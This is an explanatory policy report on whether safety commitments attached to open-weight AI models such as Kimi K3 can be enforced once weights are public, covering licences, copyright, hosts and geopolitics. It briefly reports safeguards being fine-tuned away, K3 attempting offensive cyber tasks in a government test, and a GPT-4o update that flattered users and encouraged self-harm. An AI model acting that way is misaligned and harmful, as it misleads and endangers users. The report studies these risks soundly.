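# Can open-weight AI models released for geopolitical reasons carry enforceable safety commitments?

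## What is an open-weight release, and what would make a safety commitment enforceable?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. A computer answers a request by running the text through a long calculation with those numbers, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Companies and governments competing over technology now publish strong models so that people abroad will build on them. Some of these releases come with safety promises, but once people around the world have copies, it is much less clear who could hold anyone to those promises.

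Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is an example of an open-weight release. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, and at first people could use it only through the company's own website, apps and API (a connection through which other software sends requests to a model and receives the answers). In the launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July, and it did so that day. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, and each takes up a little over half a byte. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so the whole model fits on one consumer hard drive.

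Running K3 is harder than storing it. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. This recommendation is for efficiency and is probably not a minimum, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card in Dell's catalogue, lists a Dell server as a compatible platform. Still, most people who use K3 will pay someone else to run it, which matters a good deal for enforcement.

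### How it differs from a service and from open-source software

Between 16 and 27 July, every request to K3 passed through computers that Moonshot controlled. The company could read or refuse any request, ban a customer, or change the model at any time. It could also stop accepting new customers, and the blog Interconnected reports that it paused sign-ups when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still has all these powers over its own service, but since 27 July a customer who dislikes them has been able to use another provider or run a private copy.

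People often loosely call such models "open source". In software, the term means that the source code is public and that anyone may change it and pass it on under a standard licence. An AI model has more parts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) separates the training data, the code and the weights, and points out that many "open" releases include only the weights, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight". The city government used the looser term when it announced K3 under the headline *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

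A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source software can correct the faulty line and publish the fix. A model made up of 2.8 trillion numbers has no equivalent line to correct, so people usually change its behaviour by training it further.

That further training is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data and computing power than the original training. It is an ordinary commercial product. For example, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for paying customers, offers on its *Kimi K3* page to adapt K3 to a customer's own data. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Özcan and colleagues note that a well-meaning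 user can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for a harmless job, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Some safeguards are built into the weights, chiefly through training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, including filters that screen requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and rules for banning customers. Developers combine safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes layers of protection in training, deployment and later monitoring, and adds that skilled attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. Once the weights are public, the developer can influence only the training layer, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to use the others.

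### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses controls that the developer of a closed model keeps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists these controls: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. The loss is permanent, at least for the copies that others hold. People can remove the safeguards, pass the file on and run it on private machines that nobody monitors.

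In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Moonshot is in the same position with K3. Another user's account on Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading models, holds a complete copy of K3's 118 files. If Moonshot deleted its own page, that copy and every copy on a private disk would remain.

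Even without a full recall, a developer can limit a model's use after release. AISI's earlier post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, notes that halting downloads can slow a model's spread and that publishing a safer replacement can hasten its obsolescence. Delay has some value. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for network defenders to prepare, and measured it at four to seven months for cyber skills. But these measures gain only months, and they do nothing about a copy that someone intends to misuse.

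Irreversibility is part of the appeal of an open-weight release. AISI counts among the benefits of open weights that providers cannot change or discontinue a model that others depend on, and that users can run it without sending any data back. For a hospital or ministry that does not trust the developer's country, this is much of the attraction, so a model that the developer could recall would be less appealing.

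### Who stands between the developer and the user

A safety promise about K3 has to bind someone, and there are several candidates. Moonshot trained the model and chose when to publish it. China's government has authority over Moonshot. Hugging Face and ModelScope, another repository linked from Moonshot's model card, distribute the model file.

The next group is the hosts, companies that run the model on their own computers and sell access. Willison found seven of them offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Amazon added K3 to its model service, Bedrock, in September. 吕 (2026), who reported the addition for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, wrote that Moonshot's rumoured revenue-sharing arrangement with foreign cloud companies had taken effect. Hosting may also involve two firms. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise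 users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes how Microsoft's cloud customers can use K3 while Fireworks runs it. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, labels the arrangement a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customer data will leave Microsoft's systems.

Further along the chain are companies that build something new from a model. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash, an end user, gives lower-level work to the earlier Kimi K2.6. A programmer who works with Composer 2 may have no dealings with Moonshot. Fortune also reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. This passed on the model's output rather than its weights, so a promise tied to the weights would not have carried over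 to Inkling.

Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to work out who is accountable for a harm. K3 went from Beijing to American cloud companies within days.

### What people mean by a safety commitment

The phrase "safety commitment" covers promises that have little in common. Some concern what the developer does before release: testing the model for dangerous skills, filtering hazardous material out of the training data, giving a limited group access first, and deciding not to publish if the results are bad. AISI regards data filtering and full-access audits as the two most important techniques. In a full-access audit, testers get the weights and can try what a hostile user would try. These commitments depend on a single company while it still has the only copy of the weights.

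A licence might also restrict use, for example by forbidding weapons work or surveillance. This duty, by contrast, falls on everyone who obtains the model, and the developer will never hear of most of them.

Continuing duties begin on the day of release and have no natural end. They include reporting serious incidents, warning hosts about newly discovered weaknesses, publishing corrected versions and cutting off abusive customers. These duties fall on the developer and the hosts, but each can carry them out only where it still has control. Suppose someone discovered that K3 was unusually good at some form of fraud. Moonshot could change its own service the same day. It could also publish new weights and press hosts to switch, and some would, but people committing the fraud with a private copy would keep using the old weights.

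### Four conditions, and a test case

For any of these commitments to be enforceable, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The commitment binds someone identifiable.
2. A court or agency has power over that person or company.
3. Somebody can detect a breach.
4. A remedy still matters once the weights are out, because it stops some of the harm, makes up for it, or deters the next offender.

K3's licence has no clause forbidding the use of the model for cyberattacks and only requires users to obey the law, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page shows. If Moonshot had added such a clause, it would have served a purpose, because the model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber tasks in a joint British and American government test, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

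The clause fails on all four counts against an anonymous downloader. The licence extends to anyone who obtains a copy, so on paper the clause covers this person, but Moonshot cannot name them in a claim. Without a name, nobody knows which country's courts have jurisdiction, and that country may be one that would not help. The victim of an attack may notice it, but would have to trace it to a person and then show that the attacker used K3, rather than some other model, on a machine nobody else can see. Moonshot could terminate the licence, but the file would still work. If the police do catch the attacker, they will use the criminal law on hacking, which applied even without the clause.

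K3's size reduces this problem a little, because an attacker who cannot afford the hardware has to rent it, and the rental company will usually have a record of the customer and the payment. This helps with very large models but hardly at all with small ones.

The first two conditions hold if the downloader is a large cloud company such as Amazon, which is easy to find and has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, and over which American courts and agencies clearly have power. But Amazon's customer would be the one carrying out the attack, so Amazon would have to pass the clause on to the customer. Cloud contracts can do this. For example, Microsoft's terms for xAI's Grok model give xAI the right to enforce its acceptable use policy directly, although the customer's contract is with Microsoft.

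Whether anyone would detect the breach depends on how the host monitors use. Microsoft reserves the right to store what customers send and receive in previews of its generative AI features in order to look for abuse, and its employees may review whatever the automated systems flag. Fireworks AI, by default, keeps no record of requests to open models or their answers. Customers have good privacy reasons for wanting this, but it means that a ban on cyberattacks could apply to every Fireworks customer without anyone checking for violations, unless the company screens requests as they pass through.

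A host can stop an attack running on its machines by closing the account, which takes minutes, adding a filter, or dropping the model. But the customer can then sign up with another host or download the weights. A host's action therefore matters most against people who lack the skill or money to run K3 themselves. That group is large because the model is so big.

All four conditions concern the power to enforce a commitment, but someone must also want to enforce it. Moonshot earns a share of what its partners' customers spend, and it published the weights to win users, so it would have little reason to exercise a right to sue those users over their behavior.

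## Why do governments and companies in competition give strong models away?

Developers publish models to win users, but rarely for that reason alone. They also want income from services sold alongside the model, a reputation, and other companies' computers to run it on. Governments support open releases partly for wider aims, such as influence over technical standards. Considering company and state motives separately is useful because a safety condition that drives away a company's customers might have little effect on its government's aims.

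### What the companies gain

Anyone can download open weights for free, so the developer has to earn money elsewhere. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes the usual plan, which is to build a large user base with the free model and then steer some of those users towards paid products. Alibaba is well placed to do this because it is also China's leading cloud provider. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its flagship language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think such choices may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia.

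DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models) have no large cloud of their own. American export controls also make it hard for Chinese developers to get advanced chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that a start-up with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Once the weights are public, Amazon or Fireworks can do some of the serving.

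DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, puts the 2025 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google at $350 billion or more, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. It also gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China, which is still far below the American total.

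Openness also helps Chinese companies with customers who distrust them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told an interviewer that a closed Chinese model had no chance in the American market because "people just don't accept your API". With open weights, customers can keep their data to themselves. Li said Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek became famous by releasing its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Zhipu's leaders saw that a free model could make a company well known and still bring in some income. Publishing also gives researchers standing among their peers abroad, and Webster notes that the attention helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

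### What the governments gain

Foreign users bring Beijing influence as well as income. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption leads outside developers to improve Chinese models, which then attract more adopters. The country whose models everyone builds on may also get to set technical standards. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that accept free models to accept the accompanying standards and governance norms. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". If he is right, a Chinese release could in principle spread safety rules too, though so far the permissive licences contain few.

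Open weights also support China's chip industry. Chinese chipmakers can use the weights to tune their hardware to a popular model without waiting for its developer. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that DeepSeek released a model in August 2025 in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. Chinese ministries, banks and the army can also run an open model offline on sensitive data, and no supplier can cut off their access.

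The United States adopted the same policy later, largely in response to DeepSeek. In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which treats open-weight models as a strategic asset, and OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month. Meinhardt and colleagues think the success of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open release. In September 2026 a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

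American companies also have commercial reasons. More than 230 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urges Washington not to restrict open models too early. They argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one provider. Many would also profit directly. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out servers. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights. They propose wider access for defenders and more outside testing, but no duty that would still apply after a model is released.

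### How far does Beijing direct the releases?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party make the strongest claim of central direction. Their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook* (November 2026), describes open-weight distribution as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent. It cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", along with state investment funds and subsidised computing. The report is advocacy, since the two Republican chairmen accuse Beijing of closing the gap with "stolen intelligence" and want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and build an American alternative.

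Meinhardt and colleagues see a smaller role for the state. In their account, the government mostly created good conditions through education, research funding and computing infrastructure, and DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. Its founder was invited to a meeting with China's premier only after its V3 model had drawn wide attention. Luong emphasizes subsidies more but doesn't settle whether China chose openness or adapted to a shortage of chips.

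The companies' behaviour seems inconsistent with a central order to publish their models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has held back some of its best models, and Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its engineers wanted to release the weights in full while its managers cared more about API income, a disagreement that an order from Beijing would have settled.

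Beijing can forbid a release, though, and Webster infers from this that officials looked at DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 and did not find the risk unacceptable. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage open source. In the same speech he called for greater awareness of risk, for AI that stays secure and controllable, and for better protection against losing control of it. Some observers took his remark about open source as a full endorsement, but Webster thinks the speech shows Beijing still weighing openness against risk, and the draft export controls of October fit that reading.

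The evidence best supports the view that the Chinese state encourages and permits open releases, while companies choose to make them for their own reasons. A foreign government that wants safer Chinese models therefore has to consider both the state and the companies, because even if it persuaded Beijing, Moonshot would still need customers.

### How many people use these models?

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models.

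Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House committees put the share of downloads much higher, at 41% over the preceding year. Hugging Face (2026) had published the same percentage in March, so the committees probably repeated that measurement rather than confirming it independently. The difference in periods may explain part of the gap with the Stanford figure, but the difference in method probably explains more. About half of all downloads are of models from individuals or from groups with no clear home country, so the national shares depend heavily on how an analyst treats these downloads.

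Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same small models repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and run it for a year. The committees' case studies are more informative because the companies supplied documents and briefings. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so a licence is the only legal tie between, say, Alibaba and Airbnb.

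Traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, shows a wider lead. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that between 5 and 11 October 2026 Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens (the units of text that models read and write), about half of the total, and American models 18.97 trillion. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that they tend to be independent developers, and price matters a lot to such developers. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.28 per million tokens of output when Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25.

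### Why a safety condition can cost a developer its adopters

If a developer publishes a model to win adopters, any condition that sends them to a rival works against that goal. The following example uses entirely invented numbers to make the argument easier to follow and test.

Developers A and B have equally good open models and compete for 100 adopters, each worth one point. Each developer decides whether to attach a safety condition, for instance a duty on hosts to screen requests for cyberattacks. Four assumptions fix the scores:

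- If both developers make the same choice, each gets 50 adopters.
- If only one attaches the condition, 30 of its adopters move to the other.
- Attaching the condition costs a developer 5 points in administration.
- Each model released without it costs both developers 10 points in expected damage from a misuse scandal, because the public and governments would blame open models in general.

| Invented scores | B attaches the condition | B leaves it out |
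|---|---|---|
| **A attaches the condition** | A 45, B 45 | A 5, B 70 |
| **A leaves it out** | A 70, B 5 | A 30, B 30 |

If B attaches the condition, A scores 45 by doing the same and 70 by leaving it out. If B leaves it out, A scores 5 with the condition and 30 without it. Either way, A gains 25 points by dropping the condition: 30 from extra adopters and 5 from saved administration, minus 10 for added scandal risk. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both drop the condition and score 30, although each would have scored 45 if both had kept it.

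If a shared rule penalises any developer that drops the condition by more than 25 points, both keep it and both end up better off than before. If the rule binds only A, B still drops the condition, and A scores 5 while B scores 70. American opponents of domestic rules worry about something like this. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that penalising open models in the United States would hand the lead to other countries.

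A large enough lead in quality also changes A's choice. If A's model were so much better that the condition drove away only 3 adopters, A would gain 8 points and lose 10 by dropping it, so A would keep it. B, with the weaker model, might still drop its own condition. A would also have to stay ahead, which is difficult. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average.

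Buyers could produce the same change by demanding safety. Suppose 30 adopters still leave A because of the condition, but 30 of B's adopters who want it move to A. A then loses no adopters overall, and it would gain 5 points by dropping the condition but lose 10. With these numbers, A does better by keeping the condition if more than 25 of B's adopters would move.

There is little sign of such buyers yet. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery expects companies to put a lower initial cost ahead of security and safety, as he thinks they always have. That is too sweeping, since Airbnb told CNBC that it uses Chinese models only through certified providers based in the United States. But this protects Airbnb and its customers' data. Buyers have less reason to pay for a condition against cyberattacks, which mainly protects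 strangers.

### Do real developers behave like this?

The record up to 2025 fits the argument fairly well. Alibaba limited two versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research use, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 the two companies released stronger models, Qwen3 and R1, under standard licences that allow almost anything. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's best-known defenders of closed models, published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such changes to competitive pressure from other open releases. Most of the dropped restrictions were commercial, however, so their removal is only indirect evidence about safety conditions.

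Alibaba's behaviour in 2026 is harder to explain this way. Early in the year it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own API, giving up the adopters who wanted the weights. Webster thinks the most likely reason is commercial. Alibaba has enough servers to run its models for customers and would like to sell them other cloud services, so it gains less from an adopter who runs Qwen on Amazon's machines than from one who uses Alibaba's. The example left out this difference by counting every adopter as one point.

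Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8, but this time it sought a share of revenue from outside hosts. Moonshot had already done the same with K3, whose licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma reports that Moonshot's income from its own API has tripled since K3's release.

These cases show that the simple argument is overstated. A developer with a good enough model can impose a condition on large hosts and keep many of them, as Moonshot did with Amazon. Alibaba and Moonshot used that bargaining power to ask for money. They could also have asked for screening or incident reports, but a host that had to pay for those as well might offer a smaller share of its revenue. Neither company has an obvious commercial reason to accept that, though a government or a large group of buyers could give them one.

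### Dependence on the next release

Sharma argues that a developer's lasting power comes from its next model and the services around the current one. A ministry can keep the weights it has, but it will need the next version to stay current, and meanwhile it may come to rely on Chinese chips, cloud services and training programmes.

Sharma draws a comparison with telecoms equipment. Chinese state banks lent foreign customers the money to buy from Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network, and mobile subscriptions rose more than tenfold in five years. By then the country depended so heavily on one supplier that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. American officials feared that Huawei's equipment would let Beijing spy on its users, but Sharma notes that no case of state espionage through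 a Huawei backdoor has been publicly confirmed. In her view, China's power came from customers having to return to its suppliers.

The House committees cite the same history to warn that removal is difficult. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural American networks. Approved costs later reached $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove than radios, because companies adapt and rename the models and build them into other products.

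Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, and DoorDash's evidence to the committees supports her. The company could need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Several Southeast Asian projects have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models. If switching stays this easy, a threat to withhold the next Qwen would mainly send customers to DeepSeek or an American rival. The threat becomes stronger as customers build more of their own software, staff skills and hardware around one family of models.

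This kind of leverage improves safety most when used on hosts and businesses that expect to keep upgrading. Moonshot could offer its next model early to hosts that screen for misuse and make the others wait, but the delay wouldn't affect someone content with a private copy of an existing model.

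## Can a licence bind the people who download a model?

The licence that comes with the download is Alibaba's only legal means of controlling how a user such as Airbnb uses the model. A licence can work as a permission under copyright law, so that anyone who exceeds it infringes the copyright. It can also work as a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

Whether a licence binds someone who gets a model secondhand can depend on whether copyright covers the weights. For example, a developer might publish a model under a licence that forbids using it for surveillance. Ana clicks "I agree" and downloads it, then gives a copy to Ben, who never sees the terms. If copyright covers the weights, Ben needs permission to copy them, and the developer grants it only with the surveillance clause attached. The developer can sue Ben even though they have never dealt with each other. If copyright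 does not cover the weights, Ben needs no permission. The developer may have a contract claim against Ana, but probably has none against Ben.

### Conditions and promises

Even where copyright applies, a person can break a licence without infringing copyright. The leading American case on this involved software that programs the chips in model locomotives. Robert Jacobsen, who ran the open-source project behind the software, gave it away under a public licence called the Artistic License. He accused Matthew Katzer's company, which sold a rival program, of copying the project's files and leaving out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the record of changes that the licence required.

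The trial judge held that Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract. This weakened his position because he had given the software away and so had no lost price to claim. He also wanted an early injunction, which required him to show irreparable harm. Courts in that part of the country presumed such harm in copyright cases but not in contract cases.

The Federal Circuit overturned that ruling in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The court distinguished a condition, which limits the permission itself, from a covenant, which is a promise made by someone who already has permission. Someone who breaks a condition is copying without permission and so infringes copyright, while someone who breaks a covenant has only broken a contract. The Artistic License allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and the court read those words as creating conditions.

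They also rejected Katzer's argument that someone who gives software away has no economic interest for copyright to protect. They wrote that free distribution can win market share or build a reputation. Berquist (2008), in *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses*, adds that it can bring visitors to the owner's website. Moonshot could make the same argument about K3. When the case came back, the trial judge found no evidence of specific harm and still refused Jacobsen an early injunction. But Katzer settled in 2010, paid $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on using the project's material.

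K3's licence has the right wording for this test because Moonshot AI grants its rights "subject to the following conditions", and one condition is that users obey the law. That may not be enough. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, another federal appeals court held that breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the breach has some connection with the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Reposting K3 without its copyright notice breaks a condition about distribution, but someone who plans a fraud with a lawful copy can argue that the fraud has nothing to do with copying.

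In a footnote, the same court treated failure to pay as a special case because payment is so central to commercial copyright licences. So a payment clause is easier to enforce than a ban on harm, even if copyright protects the weights.

### Does anyone own the weights?

American copyright probably does not cover model weights at all, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford.

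Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, mainly because copyright needs a human author. The US Copyright Office will not register a picture that someone produced just by typing a prompt, because the machine decides how to carry out the instruction. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method, but a largely automatic process sets each of the billions of weights. Their other reason is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output.

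Compiled software is the best counterexample to the view that copyright doesn't protect model weights. Courts protect a program's ones and zeros although hardly anyone can read them, and a person who downloads weights copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This distinction is persuasive for the individual numbers, but a developer could still argue that its staff made thousands of creative choices about data and about what counts as a good answer, and that those choices show in the finished model. Henderson and Lemley say only that their view is likely correct, and they want a test case.

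Developers can fall back on the argument that the weights are a compilation of the training data. But the United States has no separate right in databases, and collecting everything that a program can scrape from the internet takes little of the creativity that copyright requires. Copyright more plausibly covers the code that runs the model, which K3's licence also covers, but users can easily do without that code. Moonshot's own download page explains how to run K3 with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs that other people wrote.

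*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) reports that a German court, in a case between the music rights society GEMA and OpenAI, took the view that weights can contain copies of works the model memorised. The paper disputes the court's technical reasoning. If the court is right, songwriters gain a claim over the weights, but this does not help the developer. Henderson and Lemley consider whether a company could train a model to memorise text the company owns, so that every copy of the weights also copies that text. They doubt that any company would try this, since AI companies are telling other courts that their models do not store the works they learned from.

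### How far a contract reaches

Without copyright, a developer has to show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts find agreement fairly easily. A clear notice on the page is usually enough, and Meta makes people accept its terms before they can download Llama from the official source. But users often repost models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found that a page run by Stability AI itself let people use its Stable Diffusion image model but didn't link to any terms. One of the commands on K3's page downloads and starts the model in a single line, and the user never has to accept any terms.

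A contract claim can also fail because of a rule called preemption. The federal Copyright Act overrides claims under state law that amount to copyright by another name, and this can apply even when the material has no copyright. Courts disagree about how far the rule affects contracts:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who made it. Many courts follow this decision.
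- In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by displaying lyrics copied from the site. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court thought it was using a contract to control copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup in California held that X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts. In his view, X was creating a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had made.

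A developer with no copyright in its weights is in much the same position as Genius. But Henderson and Lemley think some safety terms could survive. A ban on impersonating real people protects privacy, and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety, so a court could find that these terms do more than control copying. Narrow, specific bans have a better chance than vague ones, and bans on building a competing model have the worst chance. A promise to pay usually survives, even in some of the stricter courts.

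A well-drafted ban on cyberattacks might be enforceable against a company that clicked "I agree", but probably not against someone who got the file elsewhere. Copyright and computer-hacking law do not fill that gap. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to people who had posted the first Llama model without permission, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not commit hacking just by breaking the system's rules of use, and someone who fine-tunes the safeguards out of a published model already has lawful access to all of it.

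### Do unenforceable terms still deter?

A company may obey a clause that might not be enforceable because a lawsuit would be expensive. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it. This voluntary compliance is the strongest reply to their argument. A large firm has lawyers who read licences, a reputation to protect and enough money to be worth suing, so a licence may change its behaviour even if a court would not enforce it.

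Deterrence has drawbacks, however. Willison's *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"* (2026) includes an April 2025 comment that Llama's restrictive terms could drive users to another model, now that good alternatives existed. Licence terms may also deter safety researchers, who tend to take them seriously, without deterring criminals. Llama 3.2's terms forbid anyone to remove its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith testing. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss penalties for companies that pile up unenforceable terms, which would make it riskier to rely on a clause's deterrent effect alone.

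Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, which would let public authorities act without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued under California's business law the owners of websites that used altered open models to make fake sexual images of real people. Many image models already came with terms that banned such images, but as of December 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over any responsible-use term.

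### What the main licences require

Some of the strongest open models now have no safety terms to enforce. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets users do almost anything with the models if they keep the copyright notice and accept that the developer gives no warranty.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are the main attempt to add rules on users' conduct to an open licence. Seth Hays, writing for the think tank CEPA, says they usually contain about 13 restrictions, including bans on discrimination, defamation and disinformation. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too. DeepSeek V3 had a licence of this kind, but Hays noticed that it left out the usual ban on using the model in policing, justice and immigration, for example to predict who will commit a crime. DeepSeek later dropped all the restrictions.

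Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama bans many activities, including military use, terrorism, harassment and practising medicine or law without a licence. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out also needs separate permission from Meta to use it. This requirement affects only a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

The terms of K3's licence are almost all commercial. A business that sells access to the model, which the licence calls "Model as a Service", must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the combined revenue of the business and its affiliates "exceeds 20 million US dollars" over "any consecutive 12 months". A product built on K3 must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" in its interface if it has "more than 100 million monthly active users" or "more than 20 million US dollars" in monthly revenue.

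| Licence | Banned uses | Terms for large companies |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2) | None | None |
| Responsible AI Licences | About 13 restrictions, which users must pass on | Usually none |
| Llama | A long list, including military use | Separate permission above 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K3 | None listed, but users must obey the law | Separate agreement for hosts, name display for big products |

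Interconnected calls the revenue limit for hosts "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models earns more than that in a year. The licences for the earlier Kimi K2 and K2.5 had only the display clause. The French company Mistral's licence for its Devstral 2 model is stricter and gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

K3's two commercial clauses exempt anyone who uses the model only internally, without making it or its outputs available to others. They also exempt anyone who accesses it through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner", a host that Moonshot has approved.

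### Llama and the Chinese military

Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool, ChatBIT, by fine-tuning an early Llama model on military dialogues. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. In a paper published that June, they described ChatBIT as a way to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

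Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also played down the importance of one outdated American model, citing how much China was investing in its own AI. Meta announced no legal action. A few days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, making an exception to its ban on military use.

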